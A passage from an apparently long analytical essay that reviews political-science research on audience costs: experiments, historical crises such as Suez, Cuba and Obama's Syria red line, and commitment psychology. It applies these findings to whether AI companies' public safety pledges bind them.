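| United States, 2023 | +0.38 | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Brazil | −0.07 | −0.79 | −0.87 |
| Germany | −0.50 | −0.42 | −0.91 |
| India | +0.53 | −0.82 | −0.29 |
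| Israel | −0.55 | −0.20 | −0.75 |
| Japan | +0.08 | −0.73 | −0.65 |
| Nigeria | +1.44 | −1.96 | −0.52 |
| All seven countries, 2023 | +0.19 | −0.85 | −0.66 |

Leaders lost approval for inconsistency in every country surveyed. Belligerence lowered their approval in Germany and Israel, raised it in India, Nigeria and the United States, and made no clear difference in Brazil or Japan. Leaders can therefore lose similar amounts of approval in two countries for different reasons. Israelis and Americans punished leaders who made a threat and then backed down about equally, but Israelis mostly objected to getting involved and Americans to backing down.

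### Why the American effect halved

The gap between 1.36 and 0.64 is about three and a half times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The table shows that the change came from the response to belligerence, which Americans punished in the original study and rewarded in 2023, a swing of 0.94 points. The inconsistency cost grew slightly, by an amount that could easily be noise.

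Bassan-Nygate and colleagues tentatively suggest that the war in Ukraine explains their results. The United States was helping a real victim of invasion when respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour, and this may have made staying out look worse and getting involved look better.

Greater support for war can't be the whole explanation, though. A president who backs down and one who stays out both end up not fighting, so a change in how people feel about fighting should affect both equally. Either threats must have become more popular or people must mind inconsistency less than they did. If Americans minded a broken threat as much as before, then making a threat must have become 0.72 points more popular and fighting 0.22 points more popular. If threats were no more popular than before, then fighting must have gained 0.94 points and people must have minded inconsistency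 0.72 points less. Both explanations fit all the American figures in the table.

It seems more likely that threats had become more popular. Respondents in 2023 may have given a president who failed to act some credit for having warned the invader. But with only three groups of respondents, the experiment can't separate attitudes to threats, to fighting and to breaking one's word.

Other changes could have contributed. The original study stated the president's party and the new one didn't, and the samples came from different sources. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues also repeated other experiments. In the United States, the effect shrank from 0.40 points to 0.24 in one on whether people are less willing to attack a democracy, but it did not shrink in one on torture and international law. Published effects often turn out smaller when somebody repeats the study, partly because striking results are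 easier to publish. That alone would not explain why one half of the audience cost changed sign while the other half held up.

For a leader deciding whether to back down, the comparison with following through is more relevant than the halved total, by Ashworth and Ramsay's distinction. In the 2023 American sample, backing down was worse by 1.02 points. Some of that gap would exist without any threat, because many respondents wanted the president to fight. The gap measures how much approval a leader would lose by retreating, but not how much of that loss the threat created.

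### Hawks, doves and broken promises of restraint

Kertzer and Brutger expected people's general attitude to military force to shape their reactions, and the replication supports this. Each respondent received a hawkishness score from 1 to 5. In its estimates, the most dovish people rate a leader who threatens and fights about 0.5 points below one who stays out, whereas the most hawkish rate the same leader 0.9 points above one who stays out. Hawks are also harsher on a leader who backs down, rating that leader about 1.35 points below one who fights, compared with about 0.4 points among doves.

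These differences largely cancel out, so the total audience cost hardly varied with hawkishness. Doves disapprove because the leader made the threat, and hawks because he didn't carry it out. An AI company that drops a safety pledge could also get complaints from both sides. Customers who thought the pledge foolish give the company a reason to promise less next time, and only those who wanted the pledge kept give it a reason to keep future pledges.

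A safety red line is a promise not to do something, so experiments on threats of force are an imperfect guide to it. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), by Jack Levy and co-authors, studies a closer case. It looks at leaders who "back in", meaning they promise to stay out of a conflict and then join it, as well as leaders who "back out" of a threat. Isernia and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that audience costs also arise when leaders break a promise to stay out.

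This helps with the problem the American figures left unsolved. A preference for war could explain why voters punish a leader who backs out, and a preference for peace could explain why they punish one who backs in, but neither can explain why the same public would punish both. Some of the disapproval must therefore be for the change of course. For AI companies, this suggests that observers can hold someone to a promise of restraint, and that the penalty for breaking it doesn't depend on the pledge-maker looking weak.

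### Excuses, and how much a president controls

In these experiments the leader usually backs down without explanation, whereas real leaders explain themselves at length. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz studied the effect of an explanation in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), in which some respondents read that the president had retreated because of new information. In their review of the research, Isernia and colleagues report that the president's justification, the president's party and the reaction of the parties in Congress can each reduce or amplify the punishment for backing down.

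A good excuse lowers b in the binding condition. Smith's account of audience costs also predicts this, because backing down is weaker evidence of incompetence when it shows that the leader is paying attention to the facts.

A leader can claim new information to excuse almost any retreat, so how much the excuse helps depends on whether people believe it. Survey respondents have little reason to doubt what the researcher tells them about the president's reasons. Voters usually hear the excuse from the leader who backed down, and soon hear opponents dispute it. When an AI company explains why it dropped a pledge, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge in 2026, observers also have to decide whether to believe the explanation, and they often lack the technical knowledge to check it. A pledge can reduce this problem by stating in advance what kind of evidence would justify changing it and who outside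 the company will judge that evidence.

A president can influence the political cost of backing down before the retreat as well as after it. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) criticised Tomz for showing that audience costs exist without comparing them with the political cost of going to war. A president may choose to back down and lose some support if an unpopular war would lose more. Trager and Vavreck therefore ran two large experiments on representative samples and measured approval of the president after every possible ending of a crisis, including war.

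They found that the president was most popular when the foreign country gave way, and that presidents control the size of the audience cost until fighting begins. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 38% of voters would approve of a president who fought and lost, 42% of one who backed down after a mild warning, and 30% of one who backed down after an ultimatum. The president would then do better to back down than to lose a war after a mild warning, but not after an ultimatum. The ultimatum therefore makes the threat believable, but it also makes a disastrous war more attractive to the president.

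Anyone who writes a pledge has the same sort of control. A company can announce an unambiguous red line at a press conference or put a hedged version on page 30 of a policy document. In Trager and Vavreck's terms, the company is choosing its own audience cost. Observers can learn from that choice, because a company that expected to retreat would have good reason to choose the hedged, less visible version.

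### When people already know what policy they want

Chaudoin (2014), in *Promises or policies*, tested a basic objection to the theory, that people may care much more about what a leader does than about whether the leader keeps an earlier commitment. Some respondents in his experiment learned that their leader's trade policy broke an international agreement, and Chaudoin compared their reactions according to what they already thought about free trade.

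People who supported or opposed free trade barely reacted to the broken agreement, and only those with no opinion on trade reacted more strongly. Supporters of the new policy had an obvious reason to forgive the breach. Opponents already disliked the policy, so learning that it also broke an agreement added little to their disapproval.

If this holds generally, it weakens the case for using pledges to bind anyone. The people who would mind a breach for its own sake have no strong view of the issue, so they are less likely than people who care about it to follow it and act on what they see. They may never hear about the breach outside a survey. In the terms of the binding condition, b would be high only among people for whom n and w are low.

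Being active in politics is different from having a fixed opinion on the policy in question, so Tomz's finding that politically active citizens especially punish empty threats need not contradict this. Few survey respondents have a settled view on whether to defend one unnamed country from another, whereas many have views about free trade. The AI case may lie between the two. Most people probably have no fixed opinion about the right threshold for a cybersecurity safeguard, so a broken promise could be one of the few things about it they feel able to judge. The researchers and campaigners who do have opinions may react mainly to the risk itself, as the opponents in Chaudoin's study reacted mainly to the policy.

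### Signed election pledges

Tomz and Robert Van Houweling reached a nearly opposite conclusion about domestic promises when they studied the "No New Taxes" pledge, which the campaigner Grover Norquist asks American politicians to sign. According to their abstract, reprinted in The American Prospect (2012), even voters who disagree with a group's pledge punish politicians who violate it.

The experiments asked people about an anonymous "Senator A" and "Senator B". Senators lost significantly more electoral support for advocating higher taxes if they had signed the pledge. Tomz and Van Houweling deliberately made the tax rise easy to defend by combining it with spending cuts and using the money to reduce the deficit. The timing also made it easier to defend, because Washington was preoccupied with the national debt and ratings agencies were threatening to downgrade American government bonds.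 Even so, Tomz and Van Houweling concluded that signatories "would almost never find it electorally optimal" to break the pledge.

A signed pledge might bind more tightly than the trade agreement in Chaudoin's experiment for several reasons. A politician signs the pledge personally, whereas a government signs a treaty on behalf of a country, sometimes under an earlier leader. The tax pledge is short and plain, so voters can tell when a senator has broken it. Voters also choose between two candidates, and a broken pledge gives the other candidate a simple criticism to make. Comparing the two studies can't isolate any of these explanations, because the studies differ in too many ways. But all of the explanations involve b and w, and an AI company could copy most of the pledge's features by having a named executive sign a short pledge with a clear test for a breach.

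Tomz and Van Houweling also argued that the pledge gives politicians who haven't signed it a reason to avoid raising taxes. They thought this could harm democracy, because politicians bound by a pledge may fail to respond when public opinion changes.

The Senate's 2012 vote on the "Buffett Rule", a minimum tax of 30% on millionaires, is consistent with a pledge binding politicians but cannot show that it did. According to WBUR's *If You Take A 'Pledge,' Voters Say, Don't Take It Back* (2012), seven in ten Americans supported the rule, including a majority of Republicans, but only one Republican senator voted for it. Of the 47 Republicans in the Senate, 41 had signed Norquist's anti-tax pledge. The senators gave other reasons for opposing the rule, saying that it would lead to job losses, barely reduce the deficit and never pass the House of Representatives. Politicians who sign an anti-tax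 pledge also tend to dislike taxes anyway, so the signers may have voted the same way without it.

Some participants in the previous year's standoff over the national debt described the pledge as binding. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said that Republicans were "terrified" to violate it, and Alan Simpson, a former Republican senator, said that many felt "trapped". But Reid had a political interest in saying so, and neither man was describing his own vote.

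The journalist Ezra Klein objected that respondents knew nothing about the imaginary senators except the pledge. Real voters know more than that, and a senator with a strong personal following might survive a broken pledge that would end a less popular colleague's career. Tomz and Van Houweling's experiment can't test this because its senators were anonymous. Similarly, a well-liked AI company with a popular product might lose less by breaking a pledge than an unknown one would.

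Klein also wondered whether politicians could escape punishment by breaking the pledge together. The American Prospect answered that each would be tempted to let the others do it. A Republican senator who privately favoured a compromise on taxes would do best if it passed without his vote, since he would get the policy he wanted and a rival in the next primary could not accuse him of breaking his word. If enough senators reasoned like this, the compromise would fail. A collective retreat could be easier to start among competing companies, because one that keeps its pledge after the others have dropped theirs may lose business.

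It may also be hard to build up credit by keeping promises. *Asymmetric Accountability* reports two experiments, with 13,000 and 10,000 respondents, that used a government's real election pledges at the beginning and middle of its term. Broken pledges often affected people's view of the government more than fulfilled ones did. Because the pledges and the government were real, respondents could draw on what they already knew, which answers part of Klein's objection. If people treat a kept promise as no more than they were owed, one broken promise may affect a company's reputation more than ten kept ones.

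### Whether the other side notices

A threat works only if the opponent knows that backing down would hurt the leader who made it. Most experiments survey the threatening leader's own citizens, which leaves out the people the threat is supposed to convince. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 1,404 Americans took the position of the country receiving the threat and judged how the other country's public would react if its leader backed down.

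Respondents correctly perceived that the leader would incur an audience cost for backing down. Whether the threatening country was a democracy or a dictatorship had no detectable effect on the size of the cost they perceived or on how credible they found the threat. Takei and colleagues concluded that leaders of both kinds of country can tie their hands with a threat. This goes against Fearon's expectation that democracies would signal more clearly.

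The experiment measured how ordinary Americans see a foreign threat, but in a real crisis the important observers are officials with intelligence reports and experience of the other government. Finding no difference between democracies and dictatorships also does not prove that there is none. Observers can be right that a penalty exists but wrong about its size, or may disregard a small one, as Quek's participants did.

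When a company makes a pledge, the outside observers are regulators and competitors. They will rely on the pledge only if they think others, such as the company's staff or customers, would punish the company for breaking it. Takei and colleagues' result gives some reason to think that outsiders can judge this, though they may overestimate how strong a pledge's audience is.

### From disapproval to a lost office

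Every respondent in these experiments is told about the retreat, usually in the sentence before the question about approval. In the replication, Bassan-Nygate and colleagues admitted only people who had first passed an attention check. This makes sense for studying how people react to a retreat, but it sets n, the chance that they notice one, to nearly 1. The text also puts the threat and the failure to act side by side, which makes the breach hard to miss. Outside the survey, months may separate a promise from its abandonment, and few people will have read about both.

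Respondents express disapproval by ticking a lower number on a scale, which has no consequences for them. They have no other issues to consider and no alternative leader to choose. Suppose that 40% of voters hear about a retreat, that it turns 10% of those who hear from approval to disapproval, and that a quarter of those who turn against the leader also change their vote. The leader loses 1% of the vote, which could decide a close election but would not matter in a safe seat. These figures are invented, and approval experiments measure only how many of those who hear about a retreat turn against the leader. The tax-pledge experiments come closer to measuring lost votes because they measure electoral support, though for imaginary senators.

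The bias can run in either direction. Respondents read about an unnamed leader in an unnamed crisis and answer within minutes, before any opponent can criticize the broken promise. In a real campaign, rivals might bring it up daily for months, and journalists might ask about it in every interview. Disapproval could then grow well beyond what a survey measures, or it could fade as the leader's supporters rally to the leader's defense.

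In *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, Tomz (2009) listed attitudes, expectations and institutions as the foundations of audience costs. Surveys of the public measure attitudes. Whether those attitudes restrain a leader also depends on whether the leader expects punishment and whether voters, legislators or party colleagues can impose it. The same public might hold a prime minister to a threat in the month before an election but have almost no influence over one who has already decided to retire.

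## What historical crises show about audience costs

Disapproval in a survey doesn't show that a leader would lose office, so political scientists have also looked for audience costs in real crises. Schultz (2001), in *Looking for Audience Costs*, explained that counting how many leaders lost office after backing down from public threats is unreliable, because the selection effect means that the leaders who would suffer most are largely missing from the count.

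Suppose ten leaders have each made a public threat. By backing down, the first would lose 1 point of approval, the second 2 points, and so on up to 10 for the last, but each would also save 3.5 points by avoiding an unpopular war. The first three back down because they would lose less than they save. The other seven stand firm because of their audiences, so the record contains no punishment for them. A researcher who averages the punishments on record gets 2 points, although the average loss that all ten leaders faced was 5.5.

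Now suppose every audience would take away just 2 points, and seven of the leaders wanted to fight anyway. The other three back down and lose 2 points each. The researcher again finds three retreats and an average punishment of 2 points, but this time the audiences didn't change any leader's decision. The researcher can't tell the two cases apart by counting punished leaders. The problem is worse if leaders with unforgiving audiences avoid making threats, because then they never enter the sample.

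Schultz suggested reading the records of individual crises instead, to see whether the fear of punishment shaped what leaders did.

### Crises since 1945

Snyder and Borghard (2011) took up this suggestion in *The Cost of Empty Threats*. They searched a database of crises since 1945 for threats by democracies against authoritarian states, then studied in detail the four that looked most favourable to the theory. They checked how clear each threat was, whether anyone at home punished the leader and for what, and whether the other side had thought about the leader's domestic audience. Their evidence included opinion polls, newspapers and legislative speeches.

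The best evidence for audience costs would be a case in which the public opposed using force, the leader threatened it anyway, and the public then punished the leader for backing down. Since the public had not wanted force used, it could only be punishing the leader for breaking the threat. Snyder and Borghard found no clear case of this. They concluded that audience costs rarely matter much in a crisis, and gave four reasons.

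One lesson of historical crises is that the public cares more about the policy than about consistency. In the Suez crisis of 1956, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal. Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt, then gave Israel and Egypt 12 hours to pull back from the canal and demanded that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it. When Egypt refused, Britain and France bombed its airfields and landed a small force. They stopped within days because the United States threatened to cut off financial help while the pound was in trouble.

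In September, 49% of Britons had opposed sending Egypt an ultimatum and 34% had supported it. Shortly after the ceasefire, 53% agreed with how Prime Minister Anthony Eden had handled the situation. In December, 53% thought Britain was right to accept the ceasefire, while 34% thought the operation should have continued. Eden resigned in January because of ill health, though some hawkish Conservatives may have gently pressed him to go, and his party increased its majority at the next election. The French prime minister, Guy Mollet, became more popular.

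Suez is an imperfect test, since Britain and France did use force and stopped only under pressure from a much stronger ally. Snyder and Borghard reply that a half-hearted attack should increase the audience costs of retreating, and Tomz's experiment supports this. But voters may have accepted American pressure as an excuse. If so, their mild reaction doesn't show that they would tolerate a broken threat without such an excuse.

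Another reason is that the public cares about national honour whether or not its leader has made a threat. After Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in November 1979, President Jimmy Carter's handling of the crisis at first had wide support. By March 1980, 49% of Americans called it a failure and 33% a success, and 60% wanted stronger action. Carter did not say until April that military action would be the next step if sanctions failed. A rescue mission that month failed, he took no further military action, and he lost the election in November.

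Carter's audience did punish him, but it had turned against him before he made the threat. Snyder and Borghard found complaints that he was weak and incompetent. They found no direct complaints that he had failed to do what he said, but no pollster had asked about that. The polls show that most of the punishment had other causes, but they can't rule out a small extra penalty for the unfulfilled threat.

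Leaders also avoid threats that would commit them unambiguously. Snyder and Borghard cite an earlier study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, which found no threats that created a new commitment. Leaders warned of "grave consequences" without specifying them, and those who did issue a clear ultimatum had almost always already decided to fight. A leader who had been vague could then say that the threat did not cover what the opponent had done, that a smaller response had fulfilled it, or that the real response would come later. Some presidents say nothing in public. Baum (2004) argues in *Going Private* that American presidents tend to give up the credibility of a public threat when the strategic stakes are modest.

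The Cuban missile crisis shows why leaders hedge their public threats and how hedging leaves them options. In September 1962, President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. After learning in October that the missiles were there, he told his advisers in a recorded meeting that he should have said "we don't care" the month before. Because he had said the United States would not accept the missiles, he thought doing nothing would increase the risks. Robert McNamara, his defense secretary, pointed out that the government had promised to act but had not said how, so a naval blockade would count.

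These recordings are good evidence that Kennedy worried about an unfulfilled threat, because he wasn't speaking to the public. They don't show how much he worried about voters rather than the Soviet Union and America's allies. The public already wanted tougher action against Cuba before he gave his warning, and hawkish critics had goaded him into giving it. Snyder and Borghard think audience costs usually arise this way, when a public that already wants a tough policy pushes its leader to make a threat. If AI pledges work similarly, the people most likely to punish a company for dropping a safeguard will be those who demanded it, and they might have objected almost as strongly to the lack of a safeguard if the company had never promised one.

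Snyder and Borghard's remaining reason is that authoritarian opponents do not read the signal as the theory requires. Nikita Khrushchev sent the missiles without consulting any experts on the United States, even though his foreign minister had warned that they would cause a political explosion there. Nasser did pay attention to British opinion, but he drew the opposite conclusion from the one audience cost theory suggests. After seeing films of a huge antiwar rally in London, he cancelled his plans to go into hiding and fight as a guerrilla. He took the rally as a sign that Eden lacked support for a war, not that Eden had trapped himself into one.

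McManus's *Statements of Resolve*, by contrast, uses statistics and case studies to argue that foreign adversaries do consider a president's popularity, and the views of those who could block him, when judging his statements. The two accounts are compatible if adversaries mainly consider whether a president has the support to carry out a threat and give little thought to the penalty for abandoning it.

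Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru published his uncompromising letters to China before the two countries' 1962 border war, and reportedly told a colleague that he would lose office if he gave up territory. The war looked like the best example of a leader bound by his public statements, but Snyder and Borghard point out that Nehru wanted a hard line anyway and was too dominant to be in much danger of losing office. He and the Indian public also expected to win. Publishing the letters made compromise harder, but mainly by persuading Indians that China was an aggressor.

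### Is rare punishment what we should expect?

Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in *Audience Costs* (2012), which covers crises from the nineteenth century to the Cold War. According to the lecture notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, he chose crises that involved great powers, at least one of them a democracy, and that ended without war. He argued that democratic leaders prefer not to make commitments that are hard to abandon, that their opponents take little notice when they do, and that other factors explain the outcomes better.

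The choice of cases may have affected the result. In Fearon's model, two governments go to war when public threats lock both in, so a sample of crises that ended peacefully leaves out the ones in which audience costs did the most damage. The sample is still suitable for studying why one side gave way.

In *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, Slantchev (2012) replied that Trachtenberg had assumed part of what he set out to refute. If leaders make vague threats and negotiate in secret so that the public can't constrain them, they must believe the public would punish them for breaking a clear commitment. Slantchev also saw a contradiction between Trachtenberg's claims, since leaders have reason to avoid public commitments only if those commitments bind them, and in that case opponents should notice.

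This contradiction is less serious than Slantchev suggests. A public threat may bind a leader at home without convincing anyone abroad, and the leader would then have good reason to avoid it, since it would bring a penalty and no advantage. Slantchev objects that opponents would have to be persistently dense not to notice. Snyder and Borghard offer a more ordinary psychological explanation, that people tend to see the other side as more united than it is and to attribute its behaviour to character rather than pressure at home.

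Slantchev is more convincing when he uses Trachtenberg's own historical evidence against him. In the Moroccan crisis of 1911, the German foreign minister, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, deliberately stirred up nationalist feeling at home. Germany then accepted what Germans saw as a humiliating defeat, at what Trachtenberg himself called "a huge political price" to the government. In 1898, when Britain and France confronted each other over Fashoda, on the Nile, the British prime minister went public to reassure angry citizens and could not make even small concessions afterwards. But the public was already angry before he published anything, so Snyder and Borghard count Fashoda as another case of hawkish opinion.

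Defenders also reply more broadly that the selection effect hides most of the punishment. But some punishment must be visible even in Fearon's model, because when governments are unsure of each other's resolve, some escalate and later back down. Snyder and Borghard also point out that leaders sometimes fail to carry out threats, and we can look at what happens to them.

Since both sides expect few leaders to be punished, deciding between them requires other evidence. Private records from before a decision can show a leader rejecting a retreat for fear of the reaction. Retreats forced by outsiders also help, because the leaders did not choose them based on how forgiving their audiences were. Suez was close to a forced retreat, and its mild aftermath is evidence against large audience costs in that case. One could also compare leaders who face another election with similar leaders who do not.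 If audiences constrain leaders, those who will not face voters again should break more threats.

### Statistics on threats and disputes

Much of the early statistical work tested whether democracies, which supposedly have stronger audiences, get their way more often in disputes, rather than counting punished leaders. Partell and Palmer (1999), in *Audience costs and interstate crises*, compared the outcomes of military disputes with countries' political institutions and found strong support for Fearon's model, though the balance of military power also mattered.

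Democracies could win more disputes for reasons other than audience costs. Their governments might choose targets more carefully, or an opponent might see that the opposition party also supports the threat. Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, found a more basic problem with the evidence. The standard databases contain few successful threats by democracies, and many of the recorded disputes involve no threat at all. For example, if a navy seizes a foreign fishing boat and the other government does nothing, a researcher might record a victory for the navy's country, though nobody had threatened anything. When Downes and Sechser used a new dataset of actual coercive threats, democracies were no more successful than other states.

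This weakens the case for a democratic advantage but not necessarily the case for audience costs, because dictators may have audiences too. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argues that a leader faces audience costs only if some group can act together against the leader, the group disapproves of backing down, and foreigners can see that it could punish the leader. Voters are one such group, and the senior officials who keep many authoritarian leaders in power are another.

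None of the officials wants to rebel alone. Suppose an official gets a payoff of 2 for keeping quiet, 3 for joining a plot that succeeds, and −10 for joining one that fails, because the ruler's secret police will arrest the plotters. Joining makes sense only if the plot has more than a 92% chance of success. If the police answer to a committee instead, and an official who joins a failed plot still gets 1, a chance of just over 50% is enough. In 1964, Soviet officials removed Khrushchev after securing the cooperation of the KGB, which he did not control. Nearly all of them kept their posts, so they also had little to lose from his fall.

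Weeks found that democracies have no significant advantage in signalling resolve over most autocracies. The exceptions are autocracies whose leader controls the means of punishment, some monarchies, and unstable regimes, where outsiders can't tell whether anyone could remove the leader. Weeks's tests also use data on militarised disputes, so they may have the problem Downes and Sechser identified. But the argument about coordination does not depend on those tests, and it is relevant to w, the chance that people who see a breach act on it. At an AI company, employees who dislike a retreat may each stay silent unless they expect enough colleagues to object too.

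Democracies also differ from one another. Potter and Baum analysed 35 years of military disputes and found that voters learn about foreign policy blunders only where the country has both effective, widespread media and a robust opposition. Where either is missing, a leader can drop a threat with little fear of the voters. In the binding condition, n is then low, however much voters would have minded had they known.

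### Estimating audience costs from behaviour

In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Casey Crisman-Cox and Michael Gibilisco used each country's behaviour to infer how costly its leaders seemed to find backing down, rather than assuming that democracies have higher audience costs.

In Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's model, two countries each choose every month between a peaceful action, a hostile one such as a threat, and an attack. The more hostile choice determines whether the next month begins in peace, crisis or war. A country incurs its audience cost if it becomes less hostile during a crisis or war while its opponent does not. Governments look ahead, so whether they start a dispute depends on how they expect it to end. The researchers then looked for the audience costs that best explained the behaviour of 179 pairs of countries from 1993 to 2007, allowing for military power,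 trade, wealth and democracy.

The estimates implied, as expected, that every country's leaders lost something by backing down. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco then used the model to calculate what would happen in each pair of countries if one country's audience costs rose, and repeated the calculation for the other country.

| Effect of higher audience costs in one country | Share of cases |
|---|---|
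| The country backs down less often | 78% |
| Its opponent backs down more often | 75% |
| The country starts more disputes | 81% |
| Its opponent starts fewer disputes | 84% |
| The pair spends more time at peace | 65% |

A country with higher audience costs starts more disputes because it expects to win them. Both sides know that its leaders will find it hard to back down. But the same reputation discourages others from challenging it, and this deterrent effect is usually larger. If audience costs rose equally in both countries, peace would become more likely in 80% of pairs.

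The estimates also show that democracy is a poor proxy for audience costs. Democracies had higher costs on average, but the correlation was weak, and Turkmenistan and Belarus had substantial costs too. Costs tended to be higher in countries with a free press. Democracies with long-standing rivals, such as South Korea, Israel and India, had lower costs than other democracies, perhaps because their voters give leaders more room to avoid a dangerous war.

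Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco measure something broader than a penalty for breaking one's word. In their model, a country that gives way first incurs the cost even if it was the target of the dispute and never threatened anyone. The estimate could therefore include the loss of national honour that Snyder and Borghard distinguish from audience costs. It could also include other motives for persisting that the model leaves out. The results are good evidence that governments act as if backing down were costly, but they do not show that audiences impose the cost because a leader broke a public pledge. The finding about peace is calculated from the model, and nobody has observed audience costs rising everywhere.

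### Obama's red line in Syria

President Barack Obama set the best-known modern red line while answering a reporter at a press conference on 20 August 2012, during Syria's civil war. He said that a red line for the United States would be seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that this would "change my calculus". He did not promise to attack. His words were as vague as most of the threats that Snyder and Borghard studied, which left him free to choose how to respond, and at first he used that freedom. When the White House concluded in June 2013 that Syrian government forces had used chemical weapons on a small scale, he promised military support to the rebels.

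On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs near Damascus. The American government blamed President Bashar al-Assad's forces and put the number of dead at 1,429. Obama prepared to strike. On 29 August the British Parliament voted against taking part, and two days later Obama announced that he had decided to attack but would ask Congress to authorise it first. Newspaper vote counts suggested that the House of Representatives would refuse.

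Then John Kerry, the secretary of state, remarked that Assad could avoid an attack by handing over his chemical weapons, and Russia took up the idea. On 10 September, Obama asked Congress to postpone its vote. The United States and Russia agreed on a plan four days later, and Obama never carried out the strike. By June 2014, Syria had given up the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared. But it continued to use chemical weapons, and international investigators blamed the government for another sarin attack in April 2017.

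In a Pew Research Center poll taken as August ended, 48% of Americans opposed the strikes and 29% favoured them. A week later, while Obama was arguing for them, opposition had risen to 63%. When he decided to delay the strikes and pursue diplomacy, 67% approved and 23% disapproved. This closely resembles the British reaction to the Suez ceasefire, and it fits Snyder and Borghard's claim that a public which opposes using force does not punish a leader for failing to use it.

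But the poll does not measure the audience cost. Its question combined a delay with a diplomatic plan that might remove the weapons, so people could welcome the plan and still dislike the broken threat. To measure the audience cost, we would need to know how they would have rated Obama if he had pursued the same diplomacy without drawing a red line.

It is also debatable how far Obama retreated. He had said that chemical weapons would change his calculus, and they did, since he went from avoiding intervention to nearly attacking. Syria gave up most of its declared arsenal after he threatened to strike, so his defenders could say that the threat had worked. His critics could answer that Assad had killed hundreds of people with a banned weapon and escaped military punishment, which most listeners had understood the red line to rule out.

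Obama suffered little political damage that polls or elections could measure. His overall approval in Gallup's polls stayed in the mid-40s through September. It fell later that autumn, when his health insurance website was failing, so Syria was probably not the main cause. In another Pew survey that autumn, 51% said that he was not tough enough in foreign policy, yet 52% said that the United States should mind its own business internationally. The red line may have contributed to the first figure, but the question covered his foreign policy as a whole. He had won his last election in November 2012, so voters could no longer remove him.

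The clearest complaints about the retreat itself came from officials and foreign policy specialists. Chuck Hagel, then defense secretary, later said the retreat had hurt the credibility of the president's word. Obama disagreed, telling *The Atlantic* in 2016 that he was "very proud of this moment" and that proving one's willingness to bomb someone was about the worst reason to use force. If he meant it, C, the cost a pledge-maker feels unprompted, was small or even negative for him.

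The red line still seems to have influenced Obama. He had resisted intervening in Syria for two years, and after Ghouta he came close to a strike that most of the public opposed. The scale of the attack might have led him to that point anyway, but supporters of a strike argued repeatedly that a president who had drawn a red line had to enforce it. They paid far less attention to the hedge about his calculus and treated a vague remark as a firm commitment.

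Obama also retreated under unusually favourable conditions: the public opposed the strikes, he had a Russian plan to offer as an alternative, and he did not face another election. A first-term president with a hawkish public and no such plan might have lost much more by retreating, and might therefore have gone ahead with the strikes.

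## Psychology experiments on public commitment

Many people would find it painful to break their word, even if nobody else noticed, though Obama said he was proud of stepping back from his red line in Syria. The pain of breaking one's word is the private cost C in the binding condition. It matters most when nobody is paying attention to the pledge, because it is then almost the whole cost of retreating. Psychologists have studied it since the 1950s, mostly with students and householders.

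### Holding out against a wrong majority

Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955) describes an experiment with 101 students at New York University. Each student judged which of three lines matched a given line in length. The right answer was easy to see, but the student first learned what three other people had answered. In 12 of every 18 rounds, all three gave the same wrong answer.

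In the face-to-face version, the other three group members were working for the experimenters. In the anonymous version, students sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, while a hidden assistant lit bulbs to show the choices of three made-up group members. Every student completed two series of 18 rounds and faced a wrong majority in 24 of the 36.

Some students simply gave their answers. Others wrote down their own judgment before they saw anyone else's, in one of three ways:

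- On an erasable "Magic Pad", which they wiped clean after each round. The experimenters made it clear that nobody else would ever know what they had written.
- On an unsigned sheet of paper, which they threw away after each series.
- On a signed sheet, which they knew they would hand to the experimenter.

The table shows how often the average student went along with the wrong majority, out of 24 opportunities.

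| What the student wrote on | Anonymous | Face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| Erasable pad | 3.90 | Not tested |
| Unsigned paper | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| Signed paper | 1.38 | 2.52 |

Writing on the erasable pad is the closest equivalent to making a pledge that nobody will ever check. It reduced conformity by about a third in the anonymous version, whereas writing on signed paper reduced it by more than three-quarters. If the pad's effect reflects people's private attachment to their earlier judgment, that attachment accounts for a little under half of the effect of signing.

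In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students who wrote their answers on unsigned paper that nobody was going to collect resisted group pressure as well as students who signed theirs. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students who wrote in a lasting form felt that other people could see it. If so, these students were responding to an imagined audience, and only the condition with the erasable pad isolates what people do for their own sake.

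Even the result with the pad may overstate C. Deutsch and Gerard point out that the pad stopped students from misremembering their first judgment after they saw the others' answers, which could have kept them consistent even if they felt no obligation. The groups were also small, with 11 students using the pad and 13 writing nothing. And students who stuck to their first answer were usually right and could see that they were, whereas someone under pressure to abandon a pledge may have come to doubt it.

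In one of the experiment's two series, the experimenters removed the lines before anyone answered, which made students less sure of themselves. Students who did this harder series first gave in more often over the whole experiment, an average of 5.71 times compared with 4.12 for those who did it second. Deutsch and Gerard thought that giving in once made it easier to give in again. If so, a small retreat from a pledge could make a larger one less painful.

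The experimenters also told some anonymous students, who wrote nothing down, that they belonged to a group and that the five most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. These students gave way 12.47 times on average, twice as often as students who weren't in a group, even though the prize rewarded correct answers. Seven of the 15 mentioned feeling an obligation to the other members.

### Why keep a pledge that nobody enforces?

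One explanation is self-consistency. Isenberg and Brauer (2022) note that social psychologists have long believed that people try to act in line with their idea of themselves. Someone who has promised to save energy may begin to see herself as a person who cares about the environment, and leaving the heating on would conflict with that view of herself. She may also have persuaded herself by thinking of reasons for the promise.

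People may instead want to appear consistent to others. This motive should make a public pledge stronger than a private one and should disappear if nobody can see what the person does.

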